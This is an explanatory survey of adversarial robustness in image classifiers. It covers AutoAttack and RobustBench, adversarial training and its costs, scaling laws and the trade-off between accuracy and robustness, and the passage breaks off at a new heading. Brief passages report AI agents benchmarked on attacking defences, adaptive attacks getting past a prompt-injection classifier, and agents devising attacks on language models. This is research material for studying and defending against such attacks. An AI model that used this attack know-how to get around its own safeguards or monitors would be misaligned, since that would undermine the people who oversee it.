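According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues published a checklist in 2019 that advised testers to use adaptive attacks, combine different kinds of attack, and make sure that each attack had run for long enough. To standardise testing, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack in 2020. It is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to adjust, so a designer cannot weaken the test by choosing poor settings.

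Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, which works like PGD but sets its own step size. One uses the usual training loss. The other targets specific wrong classes and uses a loss that doesn't depend on the overall scale of the scores. This loss is roughly the correct class's lead over the target class, divided by the spread among the leading scores. If "ship", "truck" and "plane" score 5, 3 and 1, the lead of "ship" over "truck" is half the spread. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change that ratio, so large scores no longer hide the gradient.

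The third attack, Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), looks for the nearest misclassified image instead of the highest loss within a fixed distance. It can therefore succeed on images where maximising the loss fails. Square Attack tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error. Because it uses no gradients, it can break some defences that defeat the other three.

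Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended models. Talluri recounts that for all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust classifiers, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

RobustBench ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack at fixed budgets, which for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in the L∞ norm and 0.5 in the L2 norm. Croce and the other founders restricted entry to classifiers that have non-zero gradients for most inputs, always give the same answer to the same image, and don't run an optimisation procedure before each answer. These rules correspond closely to the three forms of obfuscated gradients.

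The founders excluded randomised defences because a fixed set of attacks may not test them properly. An attack has to average over many random runs, and the number needed varies between defences. The score is also ambiguous. If a randomised classifier is right 60% of the time on an altered image, a tester could record 60% accuracy, but an attacker who can submit the image five times has a 92% chance of fooling the classifier at least once.

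Some defences use optimisation at test time to search for a cleaner version of each image before classifying it. Calculating gradients through the whole search can take a very large amount of computation or be unreliable, so a tester usually has to design an attack that takes the search into account.

A defence that RobustBench's rules exclude might still be good, but its designers need some other way to show it. RobustBench records a lower accuracy for a listed classifier if outside researchers find a stronger attack, because AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on the classifier's accuracy under attack.

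That bound can be very loose. In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence that combines predictions from several layers of a network that receives noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. Attacks on it produced noise that looked like the target class, which seemed to be independent evidence that the classifier processed images more as people do. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) describes a re-test of the defence on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

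| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy claimed | 72% | 48% |
| AutoAttack, in the re-test | 62% | 48% |
| Adaptive attack | 11% | 14% |

AutoAttack therefore missed adversarial versions of at least 51 of every 100 CIFAR-10 images. The recognisable noise was also poor evidence of robustness. Testers make mistakes too. The first version of the re-test contained a bug, and the table gives the corrected figures.

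Fixed tests can also mislead outside image classification. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a classifier designed to catch malicious instructions hidden in text blocked every attack in a fixed benchmark, but attacks adapted to the defence succeeded 28% of the time.

### A curve instead of a single number

AutoAttack's score also depends on the budget that the tester chooses. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, avoid choosing one by using minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that fools the classifier, as the Carlini–Wagner attack does. From the results they plot

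ρ(ε) = the share of test images for which the smallest successful change found is larger than ε.

At a budget of zero, the curve gives clean accuracy. It then falls as the budget grows.

Suppose one classifier has a robust accuracy of 60% at 8/255 and 10% at 16/255, while another has 55% and 30%. A leaderboard that uses 8/255 ranks the first higher, but the second would be a much better choice against an attacker willing to make slightly more visible changes.

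Scionis and colleagues found many such reversals among 20 CIFAR-10 defences and 10 ImageNet defences. When they varied the L2 budget and ranked the CIFAR-10 defences with AutoAttack, 17 of the 20 moved by at least five places. All ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two places under L∞. Some of this movement probably matters little, because defences can swap places over tiny differences in accuracy when the budget is very small or very large.

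One of the CIFAR-10 defences had a robust accuracy of 66.5% under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, behind two others at 67.8%. But it ranked first when Scionis and colleagues compared the area under the whole L∞ curve, so it must outperform those two at some other budgets. Its designers had trained it to resist L∞ attacks, and it ranked only 16th out of 20 under L2.

Curves can also save computing time. A longer search can only lower a curve, so if a quick test already puts a new defence's curve below that of a thoroughly tested, established defence, Scionis and colleagues would reject the new one without further testing. This is sensible, but it compares two upper bounds, and a stronger attack might still show that the established defence is the weaker of the two.

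At the standard budgets, the new attacks are not clearly better than AutoAttack. Scionis and colleagues compared them on 13 defences they had not used to select the attacks. When allowed the most computation, the new attacks lowered accuracy under L2 by an average of 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. Under L∞, AutoAttack lowered it by 0.2 points more.

These small differences are mildly reassuring about AutoAttack's scores for adversarially trained classifiers, the only kind in the sample. They don't show whether its scores are reliable for defences that mask gradients, because every attack in the new collection relies on gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the collection can't evaluate such defences faithfully. Adding black-box attacks would help, but a tester would still need to examine an unusual defence individually.

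### Can AI agents do the testing?

Adaptive attacks take experts time, and researchers publish new defences faster than experts can examine them. Carlini and colleagues created AutoAdvExBench in March 2025 to measure how well AI agents can carry out these attacks. It includes 51 implementations of defences from real research code and 24 published defences rewritten for a self-study course to be easy to analyse. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within the budget. It defeats a defence if it cuts accuracy to less than half of what it was on the unaltered images.

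Carlini and colleagues published further results that July, with a newer model and with several agents combined.

| Agent | Course exercises defeated | Research code defeated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The March paper gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on research code as 13% in the abstract but 17%, or 9 of the 51, in a chart caption. With either figure, the gap between exercises and research code is large. Success on the exercises was also a poor guide to success against real defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 scored almost the same on the exercises, but Opus 4 defeated more than twice as many of the real defences.

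Much of the difficulty was in getting old research software to work. Of the 51 real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran 31 in the required form and obtained gradients from 22. A single-step attack then worked on 13, and the final attack defeated 11. No model defeated any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that version did not contain. But some failures involved the central problem of testing, because the agent never found the right remedy when a defence gave gradients that did not help the attack.

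The defences that survived this benchmark may still be weak, because an agent's failure to break a defence is no better evidence of robustness than any other failed attack. A defeat in the benchmark doesn't prove that the original defence is weak either, since Carlini and colleagues simplified some of the defences and may have used poor settings for others.

The scores are from mid-2025 and probably understate what agents can do now. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised new white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

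## Does training on attacked inputs help?

Adversarial training means attacking the training images while a classifier is learning, and teaching it the correct labels for the attacked versions. Every classifier that does well on RobustBench relies on it, according to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026). On CIFAR-10, at a perturbation budget of 8/255, it has raised robust accuracy from almost nothing to about 75%, using an enormous amount of computation. The protection is strongest against the kind of change used in training.

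### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget. Mądry and colleagues write this as

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over images x with correct labels y. The maximum is the attacker's problem and the minimum is the developer's. If a developer could bring the whole expression close to zero, almost no allowed change would fool the classifier. In practice, nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a deep network. Developers approximate it with an attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD), so the trained classifier comes with no guarantee.

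For a linear classifier, the maximum can be computed exactly, which shows what this kind of training does. Suppose the classifier separates ships from trucks, and one pixel value is on average 0.01 above the midpoint between the classes in pictures of ships and 0.01 below it in pictures of trucks. This is weak but useful evidence on ordinary images. An attacker with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, can move the value three times as far in the wrong direction, so the classifier does better under attack if it ignores this value, and adversarial training pushes the value's weight towards zero. Ilyas and colleagues call faint patterns of this kind non-robust features.

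### One training step

With the settings that Bartoldson and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, a training step goes roughly like this:

1. Take a batch of 1,024 labelled images.
2. Move each image to a random point within 8/255 of the original.
3. Hold the parameters fixed and run ten steps of PGD, changing each pixel value by 2/255 per step to increase the loss.
4. Hold the attacked images fixed and calculate how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter.
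5. Adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, then start again with a new batch.

The developer has to attack an image again each time it appears in training, because a change that worked against the old parameters may not work against the new ones.

The fourth step treats the attacked image as fixed, although adjusting the parameters can also change the attacker's best move. Danskin's theorem, a standard result in optimisation, lets the developer ignore this change. At the attacker's best point, a small shift in the attack barely changes the loss, just as a small step from the top of a hill barely changes your height. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and a typical network trained with PGD has neither. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

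They also found that robustness takes a larger network. A very small network trained on handwritten digits with PGD gave every image the same label, although the same network was accurate after ordinary training. A boundary that stays some distance from every training image has to be more complicated than one that only separates the classes.

### TRADES and its weight β

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced TRADES, the most common variant. The paper divides a classifier's error under attack into two parts. The natural error is the share of unaltered images it gets wrong. The boundary error is the share it gets right but would get wrong after some allowed change. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained got 12.7% of unaltered images wrong and 54.2% wrong under 20 steps of PGD, so its boundary error was at least 41.5%.

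TRADES has a separate term for each part. With the weight written as β, as in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022), the loss for one image is

L(x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D(p(x), p(x + δ)).

The first term is the usual loss on the unaltered image. In the second, p(x) is the set of probabilities the classifier gives for the image, and D measures how much they change under attack. D is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The second term doesn't use the correct label, so it penalises any change in the classifier's answer, whether or not the original answer was right.

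β sets how much consistency matters compared with accuracy on unaltered images. Suppose two classifiers look at a picture of a ship, and "truck" is the only other class.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "ship", unaltered image | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Probability of "ship", attacked image | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Loss on the unaltered image | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Divergence under attack | 0.23 | 0.02 |
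| TRADES loss, β = 1 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| TRADES loss, β = 5 | 1.24 | 0.46 |

Training on the attacked image alone would give the confident classifier and the consistent one the same loss. TRADES gives the confident one a lower loss when β is 1 and the consistent one a lower loss when β is 5, the value Bartoldson and colleagues used. This helps explain why robust networks are often less confident in their correct answers.

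### The cost of attacking every image

Bartoldson and colleagues measured the cost of a training step in forward passes, where one forward pass means running an image through the network once. An ordinary step costs about three: one to get the scores and the equivalent of two to calculate the gradient for the parameters. Adversarial training with TRADES costs about 27:

- One pass gives the scores for the unaltered image.
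- Ten attack steps cost two passes each, one for the scores and about one for the gradient with respect to the image.
- The final update costs six, twice as much as usual, because it uses both the unaltered and the attacked image.

Each step is therefore about nine times as expensive as an ordinary one, and most of the extra cost comes from the attack.

Training with the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes less computation than training with PGD, but it can fail badly. Mądry and colleagues found that at larger budgets their networks learned to cope with the narrow set of images FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. Researchers now call a sudden failure of this kind catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), networks trained with FGSM kept 75% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 2/255 and 62% at 4/255, about as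 much as networks trained with more careful one-step methods. At the largest budget, their robust accuracy was zero. Clean accuracy stays high when this happens, so a developer who checked only that would not notice the failure.

Newer one-step methods avoid the collapse, but their scores need careful checking. The method proposed in the same paper kept 51% accuracy at 8/255 under 50 steps of PGD, but only 42% under AutoAttack. For networks trained with ten attack steps, Bartoldson and colleagues reported a gap of about one point between their own PGD test and AutoAttack. *SORA* (2026) presents another one-step method, which matched or beat other fast methods on every dataset tested. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, its robust accuracy was 18.6% at 8/255, so one-step training is still far from making classifiers robust on larger images.

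Training on stronger attacks doesn't prevent a slower problem called robust overfitting. As training goes on, the loss on attacked training images keeps falling and clean accuracy holds steady, but robust accuracy on new images starts to decline. The network is memorising how to resist attacks on particular training images. Huang and colleagues think that training on large numbers of synthetic images is probably the most effective remedy so far.

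### From 46% to 75% on CIFAR-10

The table shows the best-known results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The figures for 2020 and 2021 come from Talluri, and those for 2023 from Huang and colleagues. The 2017 figure was measured with 20 steps of PGD and the rest with AutoAttack, which would probably have made the 2017 figure slightly lower.

| Year | Main change | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Training with PGD | 45.8% |
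| 2020 | Larger network and extra photographs | 65.9% |
| 2021 | Generated images instead of extra photographs | 66.1% |
| 2023 | 50 million images from a better diffusion model | 70.7% |
| 2023 | The same, with a modified network | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images and a better-chosen network size | 73.7% |
| 2024 | MeanSparse, added to the previous network | 75.3% |

Much of the progress since 2020 has come from training on synthetic images made by diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and can then generate new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Among the classifiers that Huang and colleagues compare, one trained without synthetic images had a robust accuracy of 55.3%, one trained with a million had 63.4%, and the same design trained with 20 million had 67.3%. The networks and the length of training also differed,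 so the synthetic images don't account for all of the improvement.

These images help even though the diffusion model learned from the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier. A classifier that sees those photographs hundreds of times can memorise them, and a steady supply of new images makes that much harder. This fits the finding of Schmidt and colleagues that a classifier needs more examples to be robust than to be accurate. Researchers usually credit the quality of the images as well, but Huang and colleagues are less sure, because synthetic images are easier to classify than real ones and this might explain part of the benefit.

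The last gain in the table involved no further training. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, modified the network that Bartoldson and colleagues had trained. For each channel, a group of internal values that respond to the same pattern, they calculated the mean and standard deviation over the training images. The modified network replaces values close to the mean with the mean itself and leaves the others unchanged. Small fluctuations around the mean carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit them. The change raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

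The gain of 1.6 points is less certain than the gains from training. The gradient is zero wherever the network substitutes the mean, so part of the gain may come from gradient masking. This is somewhat less of a concern because AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. Amini and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, but only on a small network.

MeanSparse still appears to hold the record. It ranked first on CIFAR-10 when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed all 186 adversarially trained models on four RobustBench leaderboards in July 2026. The newest model listed was from 2024. The best CIFAR-10 classifier that Huang and colleagues trained in 2026 reached 72.0%.

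### How far more data and computation can go

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how much further this approach could go. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images, using seven generator settings of different quality. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss from its size and its training data:

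loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 (1 + F)^−0.28 / D^0.23 + 0.48 (1 + F)^0.16.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. F is the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far the statistics of the synthetic images are from those of real photographs. A perfect generator would score zero, and the best ones in the paper scored between 1.65 and 1.82.

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. The third is a floor that depends only on image quality. To turn a loss into an accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line: accuracy is about 1.26 minus 0.75 times the loss. Their constants give these predictions:

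| | Predicted loss | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 366 million parameters, 500 million images, F = 1.7 | 0.70 | 74% |
| Unlimited parameters and images, F = 1.7 | 0.56 | 84% |
| Unlimited parameters and images, F = 0 | 0.48 | 90% |

The first row describes their best network, which was trained on 300 million different synthetic images, with repeats bringing the total to 500 million. It scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, so the formula fits well there. The paper's best-known result, a predicted plateau near 90%, assumes a perfect image generator. With the generators they had, the same formula levels off at about 84%.

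The scaling law indicated that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network of 79 million parameters, trained on more images using the same amount of computation, scored 71.6%, almost a percentage point higher than the larger one. Another network, trained on synthetic images alone, scored 71.7%.

Bartoldson and colleagues put human accuracy at around 90%, and estimate that matching it would take about 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited perfect data. That is several hundred million times the computation their best network needed, and would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 about 3,000 years.

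The estimate is very rough because it extrapolates over almost nine orders of magnitude to a point where the curve is nearly flat. A small error in the floor would change the answer enormously. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a more complicated formula with a floor of 0.52, which corresponds to a plateau of about 87%. If that formula is right, no amount of computation would be enough. Either way, the prediction applies only to one family of networks and one training method. MeanSparse gained 1.6 points with almost no extra computation, but a developer would need many such improvements to close the gap.

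### When people can't recognise the attacked image either

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to find out why their formula levelled off below 100%, so they looked at the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, tried to classify the attacked versions and rated their confidence in each answer as low or high.

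The three people classified about 64% of these images correctly on average. If they would also have recognised the other 7,371 images, which the network classified correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%. The estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels comes from this figure, which is close to the predicted plateau.

A direct count gives a smaller figure of 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced what looked like an object of the wrong class, and most participants made the same mistake as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

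The study was small, and its participants knew the project. People also misread more than a tenth of the same images before the attack, since CIFAR-10 photographs are tiny and often blurry. Around a third of the 9.5 points that people lost may therefore have nothing to do with the attack. But the comparison also favours people, because AutoAttack optimised the changes to fool the network. An attacker who could optimise changes against a person might do more damage.

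The invalid images make a perfect score on the benchmark an unreasonable target. Without them, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.5%. Invalid images therefore explain only part of the gap, and the network still failed on 1,902 images that met the test for validity.

Removing invalid images from the benchmark once wouldn't solve the problem, because AutoAttack creates new images for each classifier. Bartoldson and colleagues want attacks that must preserve what the picture shows, which would require a better constraint than a limit on pixel changes. The flaw may also affect training. In one of their examples, the ten-step training attack made a horse look partly like a dog, and the network was then trained to call it a horse.

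### Results on ImageNet

Scores on ImageNet are not comparable with those on CIFAR-10. Researchers normally test ImageNet classifiers with a perturbation budget of 4/255, half the budget for CIFAR-10, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes instead of ten.

In July 2026, MeanSparse also led RobustBench's ImageNet table, with a robust accuracy of 62.1%, up from 59.6% for the same network without it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) beat the previous record by 11.4 points in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. One of their published models has a higher robust accuracy than MeanSparse, at 71.0%, but is not on the leaderboard.

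They did this by reducing the computation needed for adversarial training enough to use a dataset of about a billion images from the web. They trained the network on 5.12 billion samples at only 84 by 84 pixels, then on far fewer at higher resolution, and used attacks of two or three steps instead of ten. The extra images used in recent CIFAR-10 records all came from a generator trained on 50,000 photographs, so the ImageNet result is better evidence of the effect of a large supply of real images.

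### Borrowing a diffusion model's representations

To remove noise from a picture, a diffusion model has to form an internal representation of what the picture contains. Huang and colleagues found that these representations resist small attacks better than those of an ordinary classifier, but are not robust enough to use on their own at the standard attack budget.

Diffusion representation alignment adds a term to the adversarial training loss. During training, a diffusion model with fixed parameters receives the original image with a little noise added, and the classifier receives the attacked image. The added term encourages the classifier's internal representation, after passing through a small extra network, to point in a similar direction to the diffusion model's. Developers can discard the diffusion model and the extra network after training, so the finished classifier runs as fast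 as it would without them.

On CIFAR-10, the method raised robust accuracy from 55.3% to 57.7% without synthetic images, and from 71.3% to 72.0% for a transformer trained with 50 million synthetic images. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, it raised robust accuracy from 54.3% to 56.4% for one network and from 54.9% to 55.5% for another. Clean accuracy also rose in all four cases, which is unusual for a method that improves robustness.

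The gains are consistent but modest, and longer training can produce some of them without alignment. With a million synthetic images, alignment raised robust accuracy from 63.4% to 64.1%, while training for twice as long without it gave 64.0%. Huang and colleagues ruled out the explanation that any network trained on noisy images would be an equally good guide. When they replaced the diffusion model with a similar network trained to classify noisy images, robust accuracy fell to 62.6%, lower than with no guide.

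### More data without attacks

If data is so useful, ordinary training on enough images might make models robust without the extra computation of attacking each image. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 existing image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The tests used random changes of colour and brightness, coloured geometric masks, pasted objects, standard image corruptions and artistic renderings.

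Models trained on ten times as much data were fooled 3.2 percentage points less often on average, but they also tended to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two effects, ten times as much data was associated with a drop of only 0.46 points, compared with 12.5 points for ten times as many parameters. The split is uncertain because it is based on 36 models in which data and size were related, but the direct benefit of more data looks small. The kind of data seemed to matter more than the amount. DINOv2, trained on 142 million carefully selected images, did slightly better than models trained on about 155 times as many images.

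None of these attacks used gradients, and several, such as the artistic renderings, are closer to distribution shift than to an attack, so the study can't show that larger models or datasets would help against PGD. Synthetic images have helped on CIFAR-10 when combined with adversarial training, but nothing in this study suggests they could replace adversarial training.

### Attacks and budgets not used in training

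The robustness gained from adversarial training carries over well to other attacks within the same perturbation budget. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of PGD had an accuracy of 45.8% under 20 steps and 46.8% under an attack using Carlini and Wagner's loss. Its accuracy was 64.2% under attacks transferred from a separately trained copy of the network and 86.0% under attacks transferred from a standard model, close to its clean accuracy of 87.3%. An attacker without access to a robust model would therefore find the network much harder to fool.

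A classifier that withstands attacks with a budget of 8/255 also withstands those with smaller budgets, but larger budgets and other norms are harder. The classifiers in the table, whose scores come from Huang and colleagues, were all trained against L∞ attacks at 8/255.

| CIFAR-10 classifier | L∞, 2/255 | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No synthetic images | 78.6% | 55.3% | 62.3% |
| 50 million synthetic images, 2023 | 89.7% | 70.7% | 69.8% |
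| The same, with a modified network | 89.7% | 71.1% | 68.7% |
| Transformer with diffusion alignment, 2026 | 91.7% | 72.0% | 73.7% |

L∞ training gives some protection against L2 attacks. But the best classifier trained for the L2 budget, also a MeanSparse network, scores 87.3% against them, almost 14 points more than any classifier in the table. Improving robustness under one norm can even reduce it under the other. The modified network gained 0.4 points under L∞ but lost 1.1 under L2. In tests of ten leading CIFAR-10 models, Talluri measured an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points between norms.

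How well the protection carries over also depends on the network's design. On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a transformer that scored similarly under L∞, at 54.3% and 54.9%. Under L2 attacks with a budget of 2, the transformer scored 50.8% and the convolutional network only 43.5%. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that small design changes, especially replacing a transformer's first layer with a few convolutional ones, improved robustness to attacks not used in training. Protection carries over poorly to some attacks even in the largest model from Wang and colleagues. It scores 71.0% under L∞ and 70.4% under L2, but 46.7% under L1, which limits the sum of all the changes.

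The same pattern appears outside these norms. Zimmerli and colleagues further trained a standard ImageNet network on images covered with semi-transparent geometric masks. The network became robust to masks of new shapes, sizes and angles, but not to masks in new colours. A developer who knows what attackers are likely to change can train for it, but has little reason to expect that training to protect against other kinds of change.

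## How much accuracy and reliability does robustness cost?

Adversarial training makes a classifier harder to fool but usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench gets 6.4% of unaltered images wrong, compared with 0.5% for the best standard classifier. Researchers disagree about whether some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Which kind of classifier suits a team better depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm each kind of error does.

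### A problem where the goals must conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem that no classifier can solve both very accurately and robustly. Each input belongs to one of two classes, y = 1 or y = −1, and has one strong feature, which equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. It also has many weak features, each with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is a small number.

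Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. Each feature alone points to the right class only 51% of the time. But their average is about 0.03 in the direction of the right class, with a typical error of 0.01, so a classifier that uses the average is right 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who can change every value by 0.06 moves that average from 0.03 to −0.03, and the classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature changes sign only if it moves by more than 1, so a classifier that used only that feature would be right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

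A cleverer classifier can't escape the problem. After the attack, an input from class 1 usually looks just like an ordinary input from class −1 whose strong feature happens to be wrong. Such ordinary inputs make up 5% of the total. A classifier with 99% accuracy can afford to get at most a fifth of them wrong, so it has to trust the weak features over the strong one at least four times out of five. Under attack, trusting the weak features gives the wrong answer. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the strong feature is right with probability p, a classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most

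pδ / (1 − p).

With p at 0.95, 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs allows at most 19% under attack, and 96% allows at most 76%.

Unlimited data would not remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness here, because it comes from the problem itself. With very little data, however, adversarial training can improve ordinary accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues saw this most clearly on handwritten digits, but the benefit disappeared as they added training images.

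The proof shows that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but not that they do in photographs. People seem to be a counterexample, since they recognise most attacked images. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, possibly because they ignore fragile patterns that the models use. Ilyas and colleagues later showed experimentally that CIFAR-10 contains such patterns, which they call non-robust features.

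### Do photographs have the same problem?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that robustness need not reduce accuracy. They found that images of different classes are well separated in standard datasets, and proved that a classifier whose scores change slowly enough between nearby images could be both accurate and robust on such data. They attribute the trade-off seen in practice to current training methods, which either let the scores change too quickly or produce classifiers that don't perform well enough on new images.

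Separation between the images in a collection does not guarantee that an accurate and robust classifier exists for new images. Accuracy and robustness provably conflict in the problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, yet any realistic sample from it would also be well separated, because two inputs with 10,000 noisy values almost certainly differ by more than 1 in at least one of them.

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* attributes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy to how researchers define robustness. Suppose a blurry picture has a 90% chance of showing a ship, and a slightly altered version has a 70% chance. A classifier that gave exactly these probabilities would be ideal, but the usual training objective penalises it for not giving 90% to both. The paper proposes comparing the classifier's probabilities for each altered image with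 the true probabilities for that image, so that a perfectly accurate classifier is also perfectly robust.

The new definition partly removes the conflict by changing what counts as a mistake. In the constructed problem, an attacked input looks more typical of the other class, so the fooled classifier would be correct under this definition, even though a patient whose scan someone had altered could still be misdiagnosed. The paper assumes that the most likely class stays the same within the attacker's budget, which is reasonable for most photographs but false in the constructed problem.

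Nobody knows the true probabilities for real images, so in practice the paper replaces the usual measure of divergence in adversarial training with squared error. With a million synthetic images, this raised one CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy from 86.0% to 88.6% and its robust accuracy from 60.7% to 61.0%. Much of the gain probably came from a lower β, the weight that TRADES puts on consistency under attack, because with squared error clean accuracy was 86.6% when β was 6 and 88.6% when β was 3. Training data are always limited, and the paper acknowledges that some trade-off remains in that case.

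### The gap in published models

Papers on robust classifiers seldom report the accuracy of a standard classifier on the same task. Bunzel made this comparison for the 186 robust models in *VanillaBench*. The gaps below are average differences in clean accuracy, in percentage points. The matched gap compares each robust model with a standard model of the same or a similar design, and the last column is limited to exact matches.

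| Test | Robust models | Their mean clean accuracy | Best standard model | Gap to best | Matched gap | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 99.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 99.5% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 96.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 91.0% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

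Comparing a robust model with a standard model of similar design, instead of with the best standard model, shrinks the performance gap by more than half on two of the four tests and by more than a third on the other two. This smaller gap is a better estimate of how much adversarial training itself reduces performance. The gap to the best standard model shows how much performance a buyer gives up by choosing a robust model.

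Neither figure is exact. Of the 184 matches, 94 use a related design because nobody had published a standard result for the same design. The matched gap may also be too small, because about a quarter of the robust models on the main CIFAR-10 test used extra training data, and the standard ImageNet models used training recipes that newer ones have surpassed.

The averages also include models from as far back as 2018. Among the ten most robust models on each test, the accuracy gap to the best standard model is smaller, at 5.9 points on the main CIFAR-10 test and 13.1 on ImageNet. It is still 21.2 points on CIFAR-100, so the loss of accuracy depends heavily on the dataset.

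### When does the robust model make fewer mistakes?

Consider the two CIFAR-10 models from the start of this comparison. The standard one is right on 99.5% of ordinary images, and we can assume that it is never right under attack. The robust one, MeanSparse, is right on 93.6% of ordinary images and 75.28% of attacked ones. If a share q of all inputs are attacked, their error rates in percent are

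standard: 0.5(1 − q) + 100q
robust: 6.4(1 − q) + 24.72q.

These are equal when q = 5.9 / (5.9 + 75.28), or about 7.3%. Below that share, the standard model makes fewer mistakes.

| Share of inputs attacked | Standard model's errors per 10,000 | Robust model's errors per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 640 |
| 1% | 150 | 658 |
| 7.3% | 776 | 774 |
| 20% | 2,040 | 1,006 |

Few systems face an attack on one input in fourteen, so a team that only counted errors would usually choose the standard model. But errors are rarely equally harmful. If an error on an attacked input does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even share of attacked inputs falls to 0.8%. If it does a hundred times as much, the share falls to 0.08%, or about one input in 1,300. A bank checking faces before large transfers might well be in that position. For a spam filter, losing a wanted email may be ten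 times worse than letting an attacker's message through, and the robust model would then be worthwhile only if attackers sent at least 44% of the messages.

The break-even share also depends on how accurate the best available standard model is. A team whose best standard model was only 96% accurate would break even at 3.1%. Against the best standard model, the break-even share is about 16% on ImageNet, where MeanSparse scores 78.8% on ordinary images and 62.1% under attack, and about 32% on CIFAR-100.

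The calculation assumes that attackers start from random images and try once. An attacker who can choose the image, or try others after a failure, needs only one image from the roughly 25% on which the attack succeeds, so the robust model gives much less protection. The share of attacked inputs may also change, since attackers have more reason to target a system they know is easy to fool.

### Mixing two classifiers

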